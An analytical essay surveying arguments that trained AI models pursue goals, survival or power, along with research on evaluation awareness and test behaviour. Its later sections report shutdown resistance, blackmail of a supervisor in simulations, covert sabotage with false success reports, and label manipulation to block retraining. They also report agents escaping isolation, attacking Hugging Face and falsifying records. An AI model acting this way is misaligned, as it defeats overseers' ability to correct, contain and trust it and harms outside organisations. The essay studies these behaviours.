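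The author does accept that counting gives some evidence, though less the further the count is from how training works, which seems about right. The argument is a good reason not to assume that a well-behaved model has the intended goal, but it can't supply a probability. Carlsmith's figure is 250 times Belrose and Pope's, and neither is based on measurements of which goals training tends to produce. The same caution applies to LawZero's claim that dangerous predictors are rare.

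### Whether there is one goal to count

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a "goal slot" whose contents could be swapped while the rest of the system stayed the same. One has to imagine such a slot in order to count goals. They think training is more likely to produce many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts. People may then attribute a goal to the system based on its behaviour.

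They think that even an explicit objective inside a system need not become the system's goal. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate many operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. With enough plans, it would find some that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They see no reason why it would choose a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because such a plan has little to do with the features that separated safe plans from risky ones in the training data.

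An agent trained on the game CoinRun gives this view some support. One part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different proxies. The first had learned to move right, and the second to assign high value to a particular location. The agent therefore hardly has a single goal.

The agent still generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to encounter. That is a reasonable standard, but developers can't test every situation, and they can't safely stage the most dangerous ones for real.

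### Failing in no particular direction

If a model is a bundle of rules of thumb, its failures may not serve any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If a robot meant to stop at a mark always stops two metres to the right, its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0. If it stops two metres to the left or right at random, its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Both robots have a total error of 4, but only the first appears to be aiming at a different spot. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

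The experimenters took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on log loss.

| What changes | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|
| The model reasons longer or takes more actions | Rises in every setting |
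| The model is larger and the questions are easy | Falls |
| The model is larger and the questions are hard | Stays level or rises, with noisy results |
| The developer's setting allows more reasoning | Falls slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 |
| Software averages several answers | Falls |

Harder questions take more reasoning, which explains part of the first result. But when the experimenters compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate. On one safety question, about disconnecting the model, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

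Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias (consistent error) much faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

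They acknowledge a large exception. Bias can arise because a model fails to meet its training objective, or because that objective differs from the intended one. They believe their tasks had no meaningful bias of the second kind. Where it does exist, they worry that it would dominate as models improve, because the other errors would shrink towards zero. Reward hacking is an example, and it can be very consistent, as the experiment with contradictory coding tests showed. The tasks also did not deliberately separate the intended goal from a proxy, as moving the coin did.

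Variable results are also compatible with a steady goal. A burglar who tries a different house every night still has the same goal each time. The measure needs a correct answer to compare with, so it can't detect a hidden goal in open-ended work, where most of the concern lies. The models are also well behind current ones, and the comparison by size stopped at 32 billion parameters. Still, the results count against assuming that a more capable model will automatically be more single-minded.

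### Training a character

Developers deliberately shape a model's aims. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how Claude should behave and why, and trains its models to follow it. If later training selects a persona, a coherent and honest one might also behave well in situations that training didn't cover, as an honest person does. Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI had an effect of this kind. Baines and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their charter-following model kept endorsing the charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

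Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that were adversarial by design, the particular training these models went through, and the results of alignment tests. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the four being reasonably independent. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could undermine more than one of them, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's report, so their review isn't an independent test of the models.

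Claude models' scores on Anthropic's automated behaviour audit have stayed good by the company's standards, but they don't improve with every release. The audit covers many scenarios, and Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, the reports it releases with its models. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised these actions as transgressions at the time. Anthropic then called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the audit, but reported that Mythos 5.1 was a slight step back in overall misaligned behaviour.

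### Models that recognise a test

Under its constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An audit can't easily check this, because every scenario in an audit is a test. Suppose a model recognises half of the scenarios as tests, and misbehaves in 2% of those and 10% of the rest. The audit will measure a misbehaviour rate of 6%, but the rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, will be 10%.

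Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity as well as in what they write. cheema (2026) collects the figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that in 43% of audit transcripts it internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no indication of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The direction isn't obvious, since a model that decides the people in a scenario are fictional might take less care.

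peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the size of the effect in one case. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. peralice gave it a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut its cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

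The line may also have made clear that honest work mattered more than the score. But the same line barely changed Fable 5.1's behaviour, so the newer model must have treated it differently. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative.

Across all of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next best model. It seemed even more honest at first, because its explanations convinced peralice that some of the grader's accusations were errors. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code.

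## Whether most goals favour survival and power

Nobody can yet say with confidence what goals a trained model has, or whether it has stable goals. Some researchers think part of its behaviour would be predictable anyway. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that a capable system will probably pursue them whatever its final goal is.

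### The argument and its premises

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and try to acquire resources. For example, a robot with the goal of fetching coffee has reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible has reason to stop people from reversing that goal, since the likely result would be fewer paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known statement in 2012. He also held that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so an intelligent system won't necessarily want anything people would like.

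The argument has four premises:

1. The system has goals about how the future turns out.
2. Survival, resources and control would help with most such goals.
3. A capable system will find this out.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs the benefit.

The first premise depends on what training produces, and the evidence on that is mixed. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked mainly on the second. The third is the easiest to accept, because the argument is probably in a language model's training data. Philosophers have concentrated on the fourth, which people often leave unstated.

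### Counting end states

Alex Turner, who argued that a network need not come to pursue reward, also led the best-known attempt to prove the second premise. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how an ideally competent system could be expected to act when its goals are unknown.

Suppose a system can shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one permanent end state, and staying on lets it choose among three others. If the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to the four end states at random, shutdown gets the highest value in six of the 24 possible assignments, so shutting down is best only one time in four. If staying on led to 99 end states, shutting down would be best one time in a hundred.

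The proof takes any assignment that makes shutdown best and swaps shutdown's value with that of another end state, which makes staying on best. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so shutdown is best in at most half of the assignments. This example has three possible swaps, which is why the ratio is three to one. By the general theorem, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many assignments favour the first action as the second. This holds for any starting set of values, as long as one counts every rearrangement of them.

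Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the system's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many possible goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a randomly chosen reward function and $V^*_R$ is the most reward the system could collect from state $s$ onwards. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the system did not choose its starting state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If each end state's value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state of being on, with three end states to choose from, has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

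"Power" in this sense includes much that is harmless, such as having two job offers rather than one. A system with random goals also doesn't always go where it has the most power. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one route leads to three end states and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. The first route gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the better choice only one time in three, because it is a detour for most goals.

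The theorem assumes that the system behaves optimally in a finite, fully observable environment. It also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the values. The shutdown result also assumes that the system optimises its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that developers try to specify good rewards instead of picking them at random. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal systems would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

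### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with retargetability, which means that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders. This kind of count can also apply to a poor planner, as long as swapping the values also swaps what it does. If every setting that leads to death has $n$ distinct rearrangements that lead elsewhere, then at least $n$ times as many settings avoid death as choose it.

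They also apply the method to the first move in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions. For most reward functions, a system that greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward will do something other than move down. This is true only because there are four other actions, so it isn't evidence about whether moving down is a bad way to gain power.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful method is one that developers can direct at many tasks. That seems plausible, but retargetability could also reduce the danger, because developers who can direct a system at almost any outcome may also be able to train it not to mind being shut down. The danger depends on which of the possible systems developers actually produce.

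Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, bring in training directly. They consider only goals for which the system's behaviour in training was already optimal. A goal also assigns values to situations that never came up in training, and one can rearrange those values freely without changing anything the system did. Suppose the system then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or go on to $n$ states that it could keep revisiting. If it cares enough about the future, then at least

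$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the goals that fit its training, counted by rearrangement, favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states this is three quarters, the same as in the example with four end states.

They assume that the system learns a goal, chosen at random from all those that fit its training. They also assume that the environment is finite, that rewards are never negative, and that the system gives a lot of weight to the future. Their last assumption, for which they give CoinRun as an example, is that nothing reachable from the new situation appeared in training.

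The random choice of goal is the argument's weak point. Rearranging all the values outside training assumes that training has no influence on how a system values anything new. The same assumption applied to arithmetic would imply that no network could learn addition from examples. CoinRun shows that training can leave an important question open, but not that every answer is equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar's proof identifies which goals training has failed to rule out, but how likely each of them is depends on how networks generalise.

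### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few people try to become one. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to show that something can be useful to have without being worth the time, risk and lost opportunities needed to get it. Gallow also argues that we can't assume a superintelligent system could get anything with only small drawbacks. A drawback is something one doesn't want, so the assumption requires knowledge of the system's desires, which the thesis was supposed to do without.

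Gallow then grants much of what Bostrom assumes and considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random. These include desires about both outcomes and how she reaches them. When Sia makes a single choice between two actions, her desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the actions are. So if she must either continue calculating digits of π or stop to turn humanity into computer parts, random desires give no reason to expect the second.

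Sia does have three biases. She is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, though the effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, she chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. She is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions. And she tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. If she can take one prize today or choose from several others tomorrow, she will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be the best.

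This last bias is essentially the result about end states, but Gallow shows that it can favour an option that makes survival less likely. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is likely to play. The game is contrived, but it shows that an option can offer Sia more possible choices while making her less likely to live to make them. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since agents tend to force decisions on one another.

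The second bias is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the more basic objection that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that accounts based on probability or on fit have problems.

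### How far a system would go

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes versions of the claim by how much power a system would pursue. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Still fewer people would want permanent control of humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a system would go that far, and proving that money or power is useful doesn't show this.

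This objection to the fourth premise seems right but limited, because an AI system may not share the values that stop people from robbing banks. Thorstad thinks it probably would share enough of them, because a system trained on nearly all human knowledge is unlikely to misunderstand its instructions as badly as a simple game-playing agent does. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and the model refused and gave good moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since Baines and colleagues' dispatcher also endorsed its charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it.

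Thorstad's objections to the theorems are stronger. They appear in an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In one, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the system only counts sheep and from which it can never return. By Turner and colleagues' method, most goals then favour Dreamland. In the example with four end states, dividing shutdown into 97 different dreams would make Dreamland the best choice 97 times in 100.

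That may sound absurd because any sensible system would see all the dreams as much the same. But then it tells us little that the original example counted shutdown as one outcome and staying on as three. The answer depends on how finely someone divided up the outcomes, just as the probability that a random line across a circle is long depends on how the line is chosen.

Another objection is that training doesn't assign values at random, so the share of rearrangements that favour an outcome isn't the probability of that outcome. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. By the same calculation as for shutdown, three quarters of the ways to rearrange these values would make a crime the best option. This doesn't mean that Thorstad had a three-in-four chance of growing up to be a criminal, because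 his upbringing didn't assign his values at random either.

### The part that does not depend on counting

A better argument for survival avoids both objections. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares options by whether one contains everything that another offers. A system that survives can usually do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed, but it can also do other things. Survival therefore offers everything that destruction offers and more, however finely one divides the outcomes.

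In the example with four end states, staying on meant giving up the shutdown state. If the system could instead stay on now and still shut down later at no cost, three quarters of the random goals would favour staying on, and the quarter that rank shutdown highest would be indifferent between shutting down now and later. If the indifferent systems chose by coin toss, seven eighths of all systems would stay on.

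Tarsney supports several other items on the traditional list in the same way. Free information never removes an option, because a system can ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. Money, energy and computing power help with many different ends, though Tarsney considers this case less secure. If a resource improves a system's prospects whichever outcomes it prefers, any system that prefers some outcomes to others will want the resource and accept at least a small risk to get it.

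These conclusions depend on idealised assumptions. Resisting shutdown takes effort and can provoke the people who ordered it, so a system that resists and then does nothing isn't in the same position as one that complied. A system might also be averse to seizing power in itself, whatever it could do with that power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about the system's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. But that reply no longer holds once training has favoured the aversion, and Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real systems will be close to random.

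Most real choices also give up some options to gain others, and then the system's goals matter again. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the system rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

| Type of system | Chance of a good outcome in the first position | Chance in the second |
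|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 33% | 50% |

Neither position is simply more powerful than the other. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a system with unknown goals will choose.

The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both systems in the table would seek it, as would most others unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more predictive if one AI system could dominate the world than if many systems and people limit each other's power.

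Even then, one agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could change the toppings by asking, which gives them all absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, they come into conflict, and one agent's power begins to depend on another's lack of it.

### Small tasks, short horizons and weak agents

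Gallow's simplest counterexample is a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery. The system does have a reason to stay on until it delivers the milk, because it can't finish the errand if someone switches it off, but it has no such reason afterwards.

A goal with an end point can still lead a system to harm billions of people if the task is large. In an example that Thorstad takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. A limited goal is reassuring if the system can achieve it with modest means and gains nothing by doing more. Being as certain as possible that the milk has arrived is a less reassuring goal, because the system could always check something else.

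A short horizon weakens the argument in a different way. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the reward in the next state counts. In the example with four end states, the system would compare being off with being on and ignore the three end states that staying on makes available. With random values, shutting down would be best half the time instead of a quarter. Less extreme discounting also has a large effect. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half of one percent of its value, so a plan that takes that long to produce a reward is rarely worth starting. This is one reason it matters whether developers reward a chatbot for each answer or for keeping a subscriber all year. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) accordingly limits its argument about power-seeking to misaligned goals that are broad in scope.

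A system's practical power in a given state depends on its ability to find the actions that lead to the outcomes available from there. Turner and colleagues point out that some course of action would lead a reader of their paper to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. In one of their examples, a state has more end states within reach in theory, but getting to them requires finding two particular actions among an astronomical number. A system that can't find those actions has more practical power in a different state.

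Suppose a system has a probability $p$ of success if it tries to take control. Trying is worthwhile only if

$$p\,V_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,V_{\text{failure}}>V_{\text{now}}$$

where each $V$ is how well the system expects its goals to turn out. If complete success is worth 1 and failure 0, a system that already expects 0.95 should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. For most weak systems, doing the assigned work is the better plan, including for those that would take control if they could. Their good behaviour is then poor evidence of what they would do with more ability.

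However, by the same inequality, even a weak system can still have reason to resist. If developers are about to replace a system and it expects a payoff of only 0.01 from complying, a 2% chance of successful resistance is enough. How real models behave when facing replacement or shutdown is therefore an informative test.

The arguments support a conditional claim, narrower than Bengio and colleagues' statement that pursuit of almost any goal favours survival and control. A system that plans competently towards outcomes far in the future has a reason to stay in operation and keep its options open, and it will probably act on that reason when doing so takes little effort and does not conflict with anything else it values. The conclusion that it would try to seize power over people needs three further assumptions, which the theorems do not settle: that its goals are large or never finished,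 that it has a realistic chance of success, and that training has not given it values that rule the attempt out.

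## What tests and incidents show

Since 2025, researchers have put models in simulated situations where someone is about to replace them or switch them off. In 2026, AI agents also broke rules on real computer systems. Four explanations compete for most of the results:

1. **Imitation.** The model does what AI systems do in the stories it learned from.
2. **Persistence.** Training rewarded finishing tasks so often that the model pushes on past obstacles, whether or not this serves any purpose.
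3. **An instrumental goal.** The model is pursuing something, and staying in operation or getting round a rule helps.
4. **Unclear instructions.** The prompt conflicts with itself or leaves something open, and the model guesses wrongly what people want.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same event, but they call for different remedies. A developer can quickly rewrite an unclear prompt, but a model that inferred without being told that survival is useful may infer it again under the new prompt.

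### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known test comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The model learned from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts that Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to The Jerusalem Post, such behaviour was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals.

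Anthropic then removed the conflict by giving the model no particular goal and having the emails say that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the supervisor. Unclear instructions explain little of this, since no assigned task competed with the shutdown. An instrumental goal doesn't fit well either, because the replacement would have carried on the same work, although some models wrote that they didn't believe this. Others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical", which sounds more like a line from a story than the conclusion of a plan. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

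Anthropic later attributed the behaviour to imitation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that newer models no longer show it. Tice and colleagues' experiments with pretraining text make this explanation plausible, but they don't show that such text caused the behaviour in this case.

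In another version, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. If it had only been playing along with a story, recognising the fiction should not have reduced the blackmail so much. But the experimenters didn't control which runs fell into which group, so whatever made the model say the situation was real may also have made it more willing to blackmail.

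### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of Palisade Research, asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

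Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that they should comply even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already argued, about Palisade's earlier results, that the models were confused about priorities. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each version:

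| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; a shutdown notice arrives partway | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

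The 7% makes the model look worse than it was, because any other action counted as a failure, including trying to save its answers. The last two rows are the most informative, because they suggest that the model was not acting out a story about an AI that fears death. If it had been, it should have resisted more when told it would be wiped, and it should still have resisted after handing in its maths, but it did neither. Its reasoning also suggested that it took the notice for part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures under the original instructions and in 89% of those after an advance warning.

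The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication with 100 runs per version, o4-mini interfered with shutdown about 15% of the time under Palisade's wording and never under DeepMind's. The exact wording matters, though, since Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried them in its own setup.

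The two teams disagree less than this suggests. Both think the behaviour came largely from an effort to finish the task, and neither attributes it to a general wish to survive. The main dispute is over whether that explanation is reassuring. A critic in the discussion below the DeepMind post argues that "I can't finish if I'm off" is the reasoning behind the instrumental convergence thesis. On this view, the clear instruction only outweighed that reasoning, and nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. The reply is that a prompt can also limit the goal it sets. The dangerous case would be a goal that the model carries from one context to the next.

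Both points seem right, and the experiment can't distinguish between them because the user supplied the goal and the limit together. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the task, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after a plain instruction.

### Sabotage and false labels

Newer models, at least Anthropic's, have largely stopped blackmailing people in the original scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for other failures and found some unrelated to survival.

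In one simulation, each model acted as a research agent at an AI company. Its workspace contained its earlier objections to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead had overruled it and restricted its posting rights. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It did so secretly in 11 of these, and in one case it made the experiment ineffective and then reported success. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of 20 runs.

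The instructions were clear, since the lead had said that the decision was final. Imitation is harder to rule out, because the experimenters had cast the model as a principled employee whom management had silenced, and most readers could guess what happens next in that story. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model did.

A second experiment by Lynch and colleagues has much better controls. A model read a conversation in which another model had plainly refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, then had to label whether the other model had complied. The experimenters changed only the stated consequence of the label. When Claude Mythos Preview was told that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the consequence was reversed,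 so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rate was 16.7%. With no stated consequence, it was 27.8%. The same reversal reduced Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 74.4% to 3.3%.

Wording explained part of this. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, though it now gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, usually because it refused. But even when the judges could formally decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time. The label depended on what it would bring about, and persistence doesn't explain this, because the correct label would have completed the task just as well. Models from other companies showed much smaller effects, but the experimenters had chosen conversations about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison between companies means little.

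### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program by using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days and gave the agents access to private data and internal systems.

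Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying roughly 1,300 transcripts. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents began looking for ways to cheat when they were assigned a program that couldn't be broken into through the specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs are impossible in this way.

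The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have got perfect marks by submitting the answers they already had.

Unclear instructions explain very little of this behaviour. The agents were told in the prompt that only the specified flaw would count, and the investigators found no agent that considered the attack an intended part of the task. Many wrote that it was out of scope. One explained why it continued: "task impossible, peers doing it". Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. The investigators found one that withdrew on ethical grounds.

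Self-preservation explains even less. Some agents deliberately ended or endangered their own runs to gather information for the others. Many of them thought their own score was already lost, so they had less to lose, but an agent that valued its own survival would still have been unlikely to do this.

Persistence and instrumental goals fit much better. The investigators called the main model a "highly-persistent internal model", and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used it. The agents also gathered resources useful for many purposes. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 aimed to get information about the scorer, 66 to get shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 to help their peers. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents sought resources to pass a test, and they attacked a company without needing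 any grander goal.

Bengio argues that it is rational for reward-seeking agents to cooperate when their goals overlap. This explains why agents shared tricks, but it explains less well why some gave help with no prospect of getting anything back. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and that training may be the whole explanation. The agents may also have been imitating people, since they organised themselves much as a human team would, with coordinators, task owners and vetoes. In one case, an agent asked permission to email a real researcher for access to data, and another vetoed the request as manipulation, although the agents apparently considered the attack itself acceptable.

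The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small and obvious tests, and in the cases they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about hiding from people. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where it tried.

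### What remains disputed about the attack

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), published a month before the investigation, took the incidents at both companies to suggest that the models stayed focused on their assigned evaluations and had no independent goals. This is broadly right about the Hugging Face attack, though nobody had assigned the agents to help one another. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents pursued the assigned objective without keeping to the limits that came with it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot.

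How training produced the behaviour is still unknown, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They had too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of it. They found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

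OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objects that OpenAI set very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points to matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed.

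### Claude on real websites

The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026), a review of 141,006 evaluations found that Claude models had broken into the networks of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later searched 481 million transcripts and identified four models that had reached the open internet.

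In this case, the instructions wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. Claude was following the test's instructions when it attacked what it took for a practice target. According to Axios, one model stopped part of its attack when it realised that the system it had entered was not part of the exercise. This is some evidence that the false description caused the attacks, although Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

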